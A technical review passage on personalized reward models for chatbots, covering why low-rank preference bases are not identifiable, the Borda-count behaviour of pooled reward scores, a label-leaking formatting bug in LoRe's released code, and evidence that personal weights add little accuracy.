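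Suppose again that the embedding records only conciseness and warmth. If V is the identity matrix, the basis directions are pure conciseness, (1, 0), and pure warmth, (0, 1). A user called Eva has weights w = (2, 1). Now let

R = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which has the inverse R⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

The new basis directions are the columns of R, (1, 0) and (1, 1). Eva's new weights are R⁻¹w = (1, 1), and her reward direction is still 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (2, 1). Her weights now describe her as caring equally about conciseness and about a blend of conciseness and warmth, whereas in the original basis she cares twice as much about conciseness as about warmth.

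The change is more misleading for Ana. Her weights go from (1, 2) to (−1, 2), which makes her seem to dislike concise responses. The table gives three people's weights in four bases, and all four bases lead to the same predictions.

| Basis directions | Ana | Ben | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness; warmth | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (2, 1) |
| Conciseness; conciseness + warmth | (−1, 2) | (3, −2) | (1, 1) |
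| Conciseness + 2 × warmth; conciseness − 2 × warmth | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.25, 0.75) |
| Conciseness + 4 × warmth; conciseness − 4 × warmth | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | (1.125, 0.875) |

Enough ratings can determine the space that the basis directions span and each person's reward function within it, provided that people and responses vary along all K dimensions. They do not determine the individual directions or weights. With a rank of 8, only the 64 numbers in R remain undetermined, but the meaning of every axis depends on those numbers. Eldagla and colleagues warn against naming an axis by how closely it matches a known concept, because a different R would change the match without changing any prediction.

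Even for a single reward direction, the ratings may determine the scores it gives more precisely than the direction itself. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.372. But the two directions' scores had a correlation of 0.92 across held-out pairs, and the first half's direction correctly predicted 67.0% of the second half's votes, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction. Responses probably differ very little along most of the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, so two directions can differ along those dimensions and still predict the same choices. Random starting values don't explain the low cosine, since ten fits to the same data had cosines of at least 0.9997 once training had converged.

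### Rules that pick one basis

The most familiar rule is the one in PCA, which requires perpendicular axes and orders them by variance. The ordering is needed because rotating a pair of perpendicular axes gives another perpendicular pair. It determines the axes, apart from the sign of each, unless two have the same variance.

PCA's axes must be perpendicular, but people's tastes may not be. Suppose people's weights on warmth and on jokes vary equally, and people who like one are slightly more likely to like the other. For any positive correlation, even 0.01, the first axis is warmth plus jokes and the second is warmth minus jokes. With no correlation, every direction has the same variance, so PCA doesn't single out any pair of axes. The axes also depend on who takes part. Recruiting more people with strong views on jokes would tilt the first axis towards jokes, even if nobody's tastes changed.

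For readable axes, Eldagla and colleagues recommend one more step. They find the principal axes of people's departures from the population direction, then apply a varimax rotation, a technique from factor analysis. Varimax keeps the axes perpendicular but turns them until the squared weights vary as much as possible, so that most weights are either large or close to zero. For example, suppose four people have these weights on warmth and jokes:

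(2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2)

The variance is 2 in every direction, so PCA can't single out a pair of axes. With warmth and jokes as the axes, each person has one squared weight of 4 and one of 0. On axes turned by 45 degrees, every squared weight is 2. Varimax maximizes the variance of the squared weights, so it picks warmth and jokes. This works only if most people care about just a few things. If tastes were spread evenly in all directions, varimax would still return a pair of axes, but which pair would depend on chance features of the sample.

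Assuming sparsity is similar, but it doesn't require the axes to be at right angles. If everyone in a sample cares about only one of two qualities, their reward directions lie along two lines, and those lines are the natural axes whatever the angle between them. Sparse autoencoders apply the idea to pairs of responses instead of people. However, the list of features depends on the researcher's settings, as it did for Movva and colleagues. A common combination of qualities can also get its own feature. If warm responses nearly always contain jokes, one feature for "warm and funny" is sparser than two separate ones. Eldagla and colleagues suggest adding a sparsity term to LoRe to make its basis easier to name, but they haven't tried it.

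### Non-negative weights still leave a choice

LoRe's rule that user weights must be zero or more and add up to 1 excludes many choices of R, including the one that gave Ana a weight of −1. But the last two rows of the table both satisfy the rule for Ana and Ben. With two basis rewards, everyone's reward lies on the line segment between them, and the ends of the segment can be Ana's and Ben's rewards or any two points farther out on the same line. With three basis rewards, everyone's reward lies in a triangle, and many different triangles can contain them all.

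This freedom disappears under the extra assumption that, for each basis reward, at least one person cares only about that reward. Those people's preferences are then the corners of the set of all preferences, which makes the basis unique. Such people may not exist, and it would be hard to recognise one from a few dozen votes.

The rule also restricts which people the model can represent. Eva's weights in the last two rows are positive but add up to 2. No other pair of basis rewards would fix this, because the rewards of Ana, Ben and Eva don't lie on one line. LoRe would need three basis rewards to describe these three people, even though their tastes vary along only two dimensions. The same problem arises for someone who shares Ana's tastes but votes half as decisively, with weights of (0.5, 1) on conciseness and warmth.

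The rule is most restrictive at rank 1, where the only possible weight is 1. Everyone then has the same reward, so the model can't fit two people with opposite tastes. LoRe therefore scored 0.509 on the simulated users of Eldagla and colleagues, barely better than guessing, while signed weights reached 0.890. With a second function, LoRe caught up because it could learn a direction v and its opposite. Weights of a and 1 − a then give (2a − 1)v, whose coefficient is positive for some people and negative for others. Signed weights therefore need fewer functions, but they also allow every possible R.

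### What single anonymous votes hide

All of this depends on the dataset recording who cast each vote. If it doesn't, a 70% share of votes for A could mean that everyone chooses A 70% of the time, or that 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. With one vote from each person, the two populations look identical.

Asking each person about the same pair twice separates them. In the first population, the chance that a person's two votes differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. In the second, nobody's votes differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let m be the average that a person would reach over many repeats. Then

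P(two people disagree) − P(one person's two votes differ) = ½ × variance of m across people

Two strangers disagree 42% of the time in both populations, so the left-hand side is 0 in the first and 42% in the second.

Some people may also have no preference and pick at random because the interface requires a choice. The table adds two populations, calculated from the same model.

| Population | Votes for A | People whose two votes differ | Would answer "no preference" |
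|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Half choose A 94% of the time, half 46% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

We can't tell the last two populations apart from two votes per person, but we could if people were also able to answer "no preference". Chatbot Arena lets users declare a tie, but researchers often discard ties, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did.

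Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on simulated data that followed their assumptions, including that a person's second vote doesn't depend on the first. Real people may remember their first vote and repeat it, which would make their disagreements look more stable than they are.

Few datasets include repeat votes by the same person on the same pair, so evidence of lasting differences usually has to come from a person's votes on different pairs. This requires a way to determine which pairs test the same taste, and LoRe and similar methods use the low-rank assumption to do so.

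Another approach assumes that anonymous voters belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) reports that, even with exact vote probabilities, researchers did not fully understand when these scores have a unique solution. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that binary votes are sometimes not enough to separate subgroups and that developers need richer feedback.

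### A pooled score is a Borda count

A single reward model trained on everyone's votes still gives each response a score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied votes that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that the model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. They proved that the Bradley–Terry score then ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that gives the average share of votes a response wins against the other responses.

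This happens because, at the best fit, the model's predicted wins for each response add up to its actual wins. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins, no matter whose ratings they came from.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share won against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
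|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because it always beats C. The fitted scores give B a 58% chance of beating A, although only 40% of people would choose B over A. Without C in the dataset, A would score higher than B. So the pooled preference between two responses can depend on whether a third is included, even if nobody's opinion of the first two changes.

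The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equal numbers of votes on every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. A linear reward can't assign scores that freely, so it will follow the Borda count only approximately.

Borda counts also don't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10. Including it adds 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of users would vote against it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average value if hidden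 context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

A developer can sometimes detect hidden context without identifying it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. On the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF separately, the responses accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in the model's scores. When the researchers combined the parts and withheld which question each rater had answered, the figure fell to 53%. A developer could learn from that drop that some context is missing, but not which dimensions would supply it.

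Repeated votes can help recover how much people care. Suppose 70% of people score A higher by 1 and 30% score B higher by 3. A then wins 53% of single votes, although B's average score is higher by 0.2. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each person must compare the same two chatbots on the same task before the chatbots can be ranked by average score. One comparison per person isn't enough, however many people take part. If Δ is the smallest gap between two chatbots' average scores, the number of repeats a simple method needs grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao give better methods that need about log(1/Δ) repeats, and prove that no method can improve on that rate.

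One of these methods estimates a person's gap from the number of times, W, that they chose A in d comparisons:

estimated gap = H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

For a person whose true gap is 1, the estimate averages 0.46 with one comparison, 0.69 with two and 0.93 with five. The remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. Averaging over many people removes the noise.

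These results require everyone to turn scores into votes with the same, known amount of randomness. Otherwise a careful person with mild views would look like a careless person with strong ones. Multiple votes from the same person are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release of Chatbot Arena data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Response times may offer a substitute. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that response times make the average preference identifiable even if each anonymous rater votes only once. The proof relies on a drift-diffusion model, in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold and so decide faster when their preference is strong. But the average preference doesn't show which tastes go together in one person.

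### How many comparisons are enough

With rater identities, one can ask how many comparisons it takes to recover a shared structure. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, answer this for ideal points, the model behind PAL. Everyone measures the distance from an item x to their own ideal point u with the same metric:

distance² = (x − u) · M(x − u)

M is a symmetric d × d table that sets how much each feature, and each pair of features, counts towards distance. It contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, and each ideal point contains d. For N people, the total number of comparisons must therefore be at least

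d(d + 1)/2 + N × d

and each person must contribute at least d. With ten features, M has 55 numbers. A person alone would need 65 comparisons, while 55 people could share the cost of M and give 11 each. These minimums assume that every comparison reveals exactly how much closer one item is than the other. They also require at least 66 different items.

Binary answers carry less information. To predict them well, the researchers need on the order of d² + Nd comparisons in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. If M has a low rank r, *One for All* reduces this to dr + Nr, so in a large crowd the number of comparisons needed per person grows with r instead of d. As with PAL, the proof requires at least on the order of d² people, though the researchers believe order d would be enough.

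Predicting choices is a weaker goal than recovering M and the ideal points. Canal and colleagues prove that recovery from binary answers is also possible if people's answers follow a known formula, such as the logistic function, and the study assigns pairs to people at random. The error shrinks with more comparisons, but they leave open how quickly the error grows with the number of features.

A crowd can agree on a metric M without determining a basis. If M has low rank, its axes are the columns of a table L for which M = LLᵀ, where Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped. Rotating those axes gives another table with the same product. Canal and colleagues could interpret the metric they learned because its features already had names, unlike the entries of a language model's embedding. In their test, 48 people compared 37 colours, each described by its lightness, its position between red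 and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Lightness dominated the metric.

In the colour data, a metric shared by everyone predicted choices slightly better than a separate metric for each person when people had compared fewer than about 20 pairs each, but worse when they had compared many more.

Chatbot users usually give fewer ratings than the number of entries in an embedding, d. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that if each person gives far fewer than d comparisons, their answers in general provide no information about the metric, even with infinitely many people. This is because each person's ideal point has d adjustable coordinates, which are enough to fit so few answers under any metric. The metric can be recovered if the items lie in low-dimensional subspaces, because people's answers can then determine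 it within each subspace. Canal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the metric itself has low rank.

Results for other low-rank models depend on comparable assumptions. Lee and colleagues calculate user weights from known traits and show that the chatbot policy's error depends on (traits + embedding entries) × rank instead of traits × embedding entries. With 20 traits, 4,096 entries and a rank of 5, that is 20,580 instead of 81,920. Their result assumes that the reward is a low-rank combination of those traits and entries. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses a low-rank table of users by items and assumes that each person compares randomly chosen pairs. It also sets each person's average score to zero, since only the gaps between scores affect choices. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) reviews earlier guarantees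 of this kind, which are for recovering the whole table. Factoring the table into user weights and basis rewards still leaves the choice of R open.

A study that finds a small basis from a few ratings per person has usually assumed that a small basis exists. Testing the model's predictions on held-out votes can show that this assumption is wrong, but even if the predictions are accurate, a different set of axes could predict the votes equally well.

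### Two meanings of "canonical"

A basis can be canonical in the sense that a stated rule produces only one answer. The principal components of a given set of difference vectors are canonical in this sense, apart from their signs, as long as no two variances are equal. This makes the work easy to check. But PCA also gives a unique answer for random votes, so this kind of uniqueness is not evidence about human preferences.

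In the stronger sense, a basis is canonical if independent methods arrive at it. Vodrahalli and colleagues' list could be canonical only in this sense, because no formula derives its 21 names from the votes. The methods must differ in their assumptions as well as their data. For instance, two methods that both require perpendicular axes could produce the same blend of warmth and jokes, which neither would produce without that requirement.

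Because R is arbitrary, the comparison should use the spaces the bases span or the reward functions they produce. By that standard, the results from the two halves of Community Alignment agree well, with a score correlation of 0.92. Eldagla and colleagues found less agreement between datasets. Their population directions for PRISM and Community Alignment had a score correlation of 0.61 and were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.033. The PRISM direction predicted 59.8% of held-out Community Alignment votes correctly, compared with 70.5% for Community Alignment's own direction and 63.6% for the original reward model. Both directions came from the same method and the same model's embeddings, so they should have agreed more easily than directions from independent methods.

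## Whether people's differences can be predicted from a few dimensions

Even if ratings can't single out one set of axes, a low-rank model may still predict how one person's choices will differ from another's. The test is whether personal weights predict held-out votes better than a single shared score does. LoRe appeared to pass this test easily on PRISM, but a later study found an error in LoRe's released code. After the researchers corrected the data, personal weights did not improve the predictions.

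### LoRe's result on PRISM

Bose and colleagues kept the PRISM participants who had at least six conversations and randomly divided them into 643 seen users and 643 new ones. They fitted the models on half of each person's conversations, which left an average of fewer than four comparisons per person, and tested them on the other half. The table gives the held-out accuracy, averaged over 20 random splits. VPL (variational preference learning) is a rival method in which a neural network condenses a person's ratings into a list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input.

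| Method | Seen users | New users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| One shared reward | 64.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 61.4% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 64.9% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe's lead over the shared reward is 8.5 points, about three times its lead on the Reddit summaries with 150 ratings per seen rater. The most surprising result is that LoRe does no worse on new users than on seen ones, while PAL, which matches LoRe on seen users, drops almost 12 points. Four binary votes give very little information about a person, and LoRe learned its basis without the new users' votes.

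### A formatting error in the released code

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's public code and found that it stored the chosen response in each pair as plain text but the rejected one as a Python list. The rejected response therefore reached the reward model inside square brackets, with added quotation marks and commas, and a linear reward could pick the winner from the punctuation alone. Testing on the held-out pairs didn't expose the problem because they were formatted the same way. Every direction in the basis also converged on the one that detected the formatting.

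The researchers then formatted both responses the same way and discarded the 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected response. LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the ready-made reward model's.

The 98% comes from this rerun and was not published by Bose and colleagues. But Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, report that the same error explains why the published accuracies were higher than theirs. They trace the error to their PRISM data, which puts the 71.0% in doubt. They don't say whether it affected the Reddit summaries or the simulated users.

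The error does not easily explain LoRe's 71.0%. A cue that reveals nearly every answer should have raised LoRe's accuracy to about 98%, as it did in the rerun. It should also have raised the accuracy of the single shared reward, because the brackets mark the rejected response for every user. But the published scores for the ready-made model and the shared reward, 58.0% and 62.5%, are close to the 59.0% and 63.3% that Eldagla and colleagues obtained on corrected data for the ready-made model and their own population direction. The error would explain why LoRe did as well on new users as on seen ones, since a formatting cue works equally well for everyone. The corrected rerun is still the better guide to LoRe's performance on PRISM.

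The code's second error was to load the wrong layer for the direction representing the ready-made reward model. It took a column of numbers from an internal layer instead of loading the final layer, which computes the score. LoRe's code can penalise a basis for moving away from this direction, so the penalty would have pulled the basis towards an arbitrary direction. Eldagla and colleagues loaded the correct layer and ran LoRe without the penalty, as in the published method.

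### Separating shared tastes from personal ones

LoRe gives each person a single set of weights, which mixes what they share with everyone else and what is particular to them. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, splits the weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is person u's deviation from it. If V again holds the basis directions, the person's reward is

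r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

and Vw̄ is the population direction. Ana's weights on conciseness and warmth were (1, 2) and Ben's were (1, −2). Their shared part is (1, 0), and their deviations are (0, 2) and (0, −2). Setting both deviations to zero brings back their pooled score, which ignores warmth. If real raters differ this much, removing the deviations should make the model far less accurate.

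The method fits all the votes together with two penalties:

λ_pop × ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × (average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over all users)

The second penalty discourages the model from using a person's deviation to memorise their votes. The researchers set both penalty strengths by checking accuracy on validation data. This gave 0.01 for λ_pop and 10 for λ_δ, the strongest value in their initial search, so the tuning favoured small deviations.

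The main test used 200 Community Alignment annotators with at least 50 English comparisons each and a median of 225. The ready-made reward model predicted 64.0% of their held-out votes, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67%. This 3-point gain was nearly the same at every rank from 1 to 20. At ranks of 5 and above, LoRe scored about 3 points below the ready-made model because it memorised its training data, fitting 99.5% of the training votes but predicting only 61% of the held-out ones. At rank 1, where it could memorise little, it almost matched the ready-made model. The gap between LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition is therefore mostly due to the penalties.

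The whole gain came from the population direction. Setting every deviation to zero lowered accuracy by 0.0007, or about six of the 9,010 held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across ranks and random starting values. A strong penalty could have caused this by shrinking the deviations until they had no effect, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths from 0 to 16. The deviations didn't help at any strength, nor did they help among only the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

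On PRISM, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's votes no better than a direction fitted to someone else chosen at random.

The size of the shared gain is less clear. In the fit that Eldagla and colleagues used to compare the two datasets' population directions, the gain for the same 200 annotators was 6.9 points instead of 3. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### New users and the choice of baseline

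Low-rank methods should help most with people who have given only a few ratings. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the basis and the population direction to 140 of the annotators, froze both, and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60. The table gives the accuracy on these 60 users' held-out votes.

| Ratings from each new user | Ready-made reward model | Population direction | With personal deviation |
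|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The personal deviation never improved on the population direction, and with five ratings it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, presumably because it fitted noise. The population direction improved on the ready-made model almost as much for these people as for those whose votes it was trained on. This supports the idea that annotators have a common taste, but counts against personal weights.

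After five ratings, the personalised model beats the ready-made one by 1.6 points, but the gain comes from learning what Community Alignment's annotators like in general. A study without the middle column could have mistaken this gain for a benefit of personalisation.

The same problem affects the test of PReF on real people. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to choose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the remaining 15, one response was GPT-4o's default answer and the other was a version personalised with those weights. The volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

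People clearly liked the adjusted responses, which is impressive given that the base rewards came from simulated users. But the adjustments might have pleased almost anyone. If most volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, one shared adjustment could have won just as often. Showing people responses personalised for another volunteer would have tested this. Eldagla and colleagues did a similar test by scoring a person's votes with somebody else's direction.

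The PReF paper compares its method with a single shared reward on PRISM, but uses language models in place of the participants. With fewer than ten answers from each new user, PReF's AUC was 10% to 15% higher than the shared reward's. Eldagla and colleagues found no such benefit in the real participants' votes. The methods differ, but the results suggest that a language model playing a person follows that person's stated tastes more consistently than the person does.

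### What the method could have detected

A method that finds no personal tastes may be unable to detect them. Eldagla and colleagues checked for this with 60 invented users, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. All 60 judged responses from the same pool of 1,200. If each user had judged responses written for their own tastes, a single direction shared by all users could have picked out those responses, and the method could have passed the test without personalisation.

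The invented users disagreed strongly. For 37% of the distinct pairs, one user preferred the first response and another preferred the second. In one split of the data, a single shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On the real datasets, this difference was roughly zero.

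Each invented user made 240 comparisons, close to the real annotators' median of 225. But the invented users never made mistakes, and the researchers left out pairs in which a user liked both options about equally. Even with these simplifications, the method matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction and matched the rest to someone else's.

The other check used PRISM's real responses. The researchers picked a direction in the embedding space and removed the part of each difference vector that lay along it. They then added an artificial preference that pointed one way for half of the users and the opposite way for the rest. Accuracy rose from 54% without the added preference to 83% with it. The users' own directions scored 88%, compared with 57% for one shared direction.

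However, the added preference was very large. At the lowest strength tested, its length was half that of a typical difference vector. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the part of a vector that lies along a random direction is typically 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the vector's length. The added preference was therefore about 32 times as large as the typical variation along such a direction. (This comparison is not in the paper.) The method still mispredicted about one choice in six, whereas a model given the direction and each user's group should have predicted every choice correctly.

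These checks show that real raters don't differ as consistently as the invented users did, at least along directions this embedding represents. They don't show that the method would detect modest differences, and Eldagla and colleagues say so. PRISM is an especially weak test because it has a median of only 15 held-out pairs per person. Community Alignment is a stronger test, and this method seems unlikely to gain even one percentage point from personalization on those 200 annotators.

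A different model might still show such a gain. The same reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, processed both datasets, and it had already been trained to predict pooled preferences. That training could have weakened information about qualities on which people disagree, since those qualities don't help to predict an average vote. The deviations are also linear, so they can't represent someone who prefers a certain length to anything shorter or longer. The result comes from one recent preprint, and nobody has reported whether it holds for other reward models.

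### A taste that does vary between people

Movva and colleagues looked for differences between Community Alignment's annotators one feature at a time. They used the features that their sparse autoencoder had already learned from the responses, such as whether a response is written in paragraphs or as a list. For each feature j, they fitted a random-slopes model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_ja z_j + γℓ), where β_ja ~ N(β_j, τ_j²)

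As before, z_j measures how much more of the feature response A has, and ℓ is the difference in length. Each annotator a now has their own slope, β_ja. The model assumes that these slopes follow a bell curve with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. If τ_j is zero, everyone responds to the feature the same way. The larger τ_j is, the more people differ.

One can't measure τ_j by fitting a slope to each person and taking the standard deviation, because the fitted slopes would differ by chance even if everyone had identical tastes. Movva and colleagues therefore also use the standard error of each slope. Roughly,

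variance of the fitted slopes = τ_j² + average squared standard error

If the fitted slopes had a standard deviation of 0.5 and each had a standard error of 0.3, then τ_j would be √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4.

The table lists the five features that vary most and the one that varies least. The last column is calculated from the other two using the bell curve.

| Feature of the response | Mean slope | τ | Share with the opposite taste to the average |
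|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

People differ far more about paragraphs and lists than about anything else. Most prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. (The table has 19% because it uses rounded numbers.) This share is calculated from an assumed bell curve, not counted from individual people. A large share can also reflect weak preferences. In the last row, 39% have the opposite preference to the average about food, but hardly anyone's preference is strong enough to matter.

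The ranking of features is fairly stable. When the researchers split the annotators with at least 200 ratings into two halves and estimated τ separately in each, the two rankings correlated at 0.77.

Some tastes also vary with demographic group. The effect of paragraphs on preferences differs by age, education and gender, and the effect of cultural or spiritual reflections differs by political outlook. But the test behind these findings has no term for the individual annotator, so a few annotators who gave many ratings and have strong tastes could make their whole group look different.

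Movva and colleagues then tested whether knowing a person's taste for paragraphs helps predict their votes. They fitted a shared model to annotators with fewer than 100 ratings. For each of the remaining annotators, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust the slope for paragraphs and kept the other slopes fixed. This raised the AUC on the annotator's other conversations by up to 1.1%. When few conversations were available, choosing those in which the responses differed most in format worked better than choosing at random.

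### Why a real difference adds so little

Both studies used Community Alignment, but only one found a benefit from fitting people individually. Differences in taste can add only a little to accuracy, which helps reconcile the results.

Suppose two responses differ only in format, by one standard deviation. A shared model always predicts that people will choose the more list-like response. Knowing each person's slope changes this prediction only for the 19% who prefer paragraphs, and most of them prefer paragraphs only slightly. Their average slope is 0.23, so they choose the other response about 56% of the time. Switching the prediction raises accuracy for these people from 44% to 56%, but the gain across all annotators is only about 2 percentage points. It shrinks further when the responses also differ in ways that matter more. For Ana and Ben, by contrast, personal weights raised accuracy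 on warmth from 50% to 88%, because their tastes were strong and opposed.

The other tastes are also hard to measure. With n comparisons, the standard error of one person's slope is roughly 2/√n. Eldagla and colleagues trained on 60% of each person's comparisons, or about 135 for a typical annotator, which gives a standard error of 0.17. For every feature except paragraphs, τ is at most 0.22. The error in a person's estimated taste is therefore often as large as the real differences between people. (These calculations are not in either paper.)

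Movva and colleagues also gave their model an easier task. It started with a direction for paragraphs, learned from the responses without any votes, and only had to estimate one number per person. It also used τ, which indicates how far people's slopes are likely to be from the average. Reward Basis Decomposition had to use the votes of 200 annotators to find the directions along which people differ, then estimate several numbers for each person. It applied the same penalty to a taste for paragraphs as to any other taste, although people vary much more in how they feel about paragraphs.

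The two studies' results remain in some tension. An AUC gain of 1.1 points would correspond to roughly 0.8 points of accuracy, about four times the variation between runs that Eldagla and colleagues report. Their method should have detected a gain of that size if it had captured the same taste. The reward model's embedding isn't obviously the problem, since they could reliably find a direction for formatting in it. But the two studies started from different shared models. Movva and colleagues predicted votes from 32 features, while Eldagla and colleagues' population direction uses all 4,096 entries of the embedding. A weaker shared model may leave more for a personal term to explain.

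One could test which explanation is right by adding a fixed direction for paragraphs and lists to Reward Basis Decomposition, with one weight per person. If accuracy rose on the same 200 annotators, the method had missed a real taste because it couldn't learn the direction on its own. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain that Movva and colleagues found probably depended on their simpler shared model.

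## Whether the names given to the dimensions are right

The dimension that separates lists from paragraphs is easy to name because anyone can see the difference. For most others, a person or a language model has to work out what the dimension measures, and this can go wrong in three ways. The label may not describe the feature. The label may be accurate, but the feature may not predict people's choices. Or the feature may predict their choices without causing them.

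In Community Alignment, for example, Movva and colleagues found a feature for environmental sustainability. After controlling for length, a response with more of it wins only about 33% of the time. When they looked at the pairs, sustainability seemed to have little to do with what the user had asked, so the annotators may have been rejecting irrelevant answers. A dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. If they were rejecting irrelevant answers, the feature's label is accurate and the feature predicts votes, but "dislikes sustainability" is the wrong name for the preference.

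### What the survey behind the 21 categories tested

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested GPT-4o's reasons on 50 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person completed 20 tasks. In each one, they read a prompt from Chatbot Arena and two responses, learned that most people preferred Response 1, and ticked every reason that they thought explained this. They had six options:

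- a detailed reason that GPT-4o had given for this vote
- a reason from the same category and topic
- a reason from the same topic
- a reason from the same category
- a reason from anywhere in the dataset
- "other reason(s)"

The researchers compared GPT-4o's actual reason with substitutes drawn from the same category, the same topic, both, or the whole dataset. People ticked the actual reason more than 70% of the time, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.7 did so more than 90% of the time. People and models also ticked reasons from the same category more often than reasons from the whole dataset, which is decent evidence that GPT-4o had grouped the reasons sensibly.

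The sample task in the paper shows how easy the choice could be. The user asks for three concise statements that are true of both cars and computers. Two of the options describe the response as brief, and the others mention a peaceful tone, the theme of a sonnet, and customisation for a project. Anyone who has read the response can rule out the sonnet without knowing why the original user voted as they did.

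The survey therefore shows that onlookers usually find GPT-4o's reasons a plausible description of the winning response. It can't show that voters chose for those reasons, because the participants were explaining somebody else's vote. They were also explaining what "most people" prefer, whereas each vote in the dataset came from one visitor. A stricter survey would tell half of the participants that the losing response had won and offer them GPT-4o's reason for that result. If they ticked it as often as the other participants ticked theirs, the survey would be measuring only plausibility.

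Vodrahalli and colleagues also conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences, because people ticked "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. But people chose from detailed reasons, not the names of the 21 categories, and one of those reasons came from the comparison they were judging. Someone who found an acceptable option had little reason to tick "other" as well, even if the list left out something important. Each task also started from a comparison that already had a category, so the test apparently excluded votes that fitted none of the categories.

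The figures suggest that people avoided "other". If they ticked GPT-4o's actual reason about 70% of the time and "other" about 8%, they ticked neither in at least a fifth of the tasks. Unless they left those tasks blank, they chose only reasons that GPT-4o had written for different votes. Some of these reasons came from the right category and may have fitted well. To measure coverage, the researchers could have asked people to write their reasons before seeing any options, then counted how many belonged to the 21 categories.

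### Whether a label fits its feature

Movva and colleagues checked their feature descriptions without using the votes. They gave GPT-5-mini only a feature's description and 300 new pairs of responses in which the feature was active. GPT-5-mini scored each pair +1 if the description fitted response A better, −1 if it fitted B better, and 0 if it fitted neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these scores and the feature's actual strength. A fidelity of 1 would mean that the description predicts the strength perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict it.

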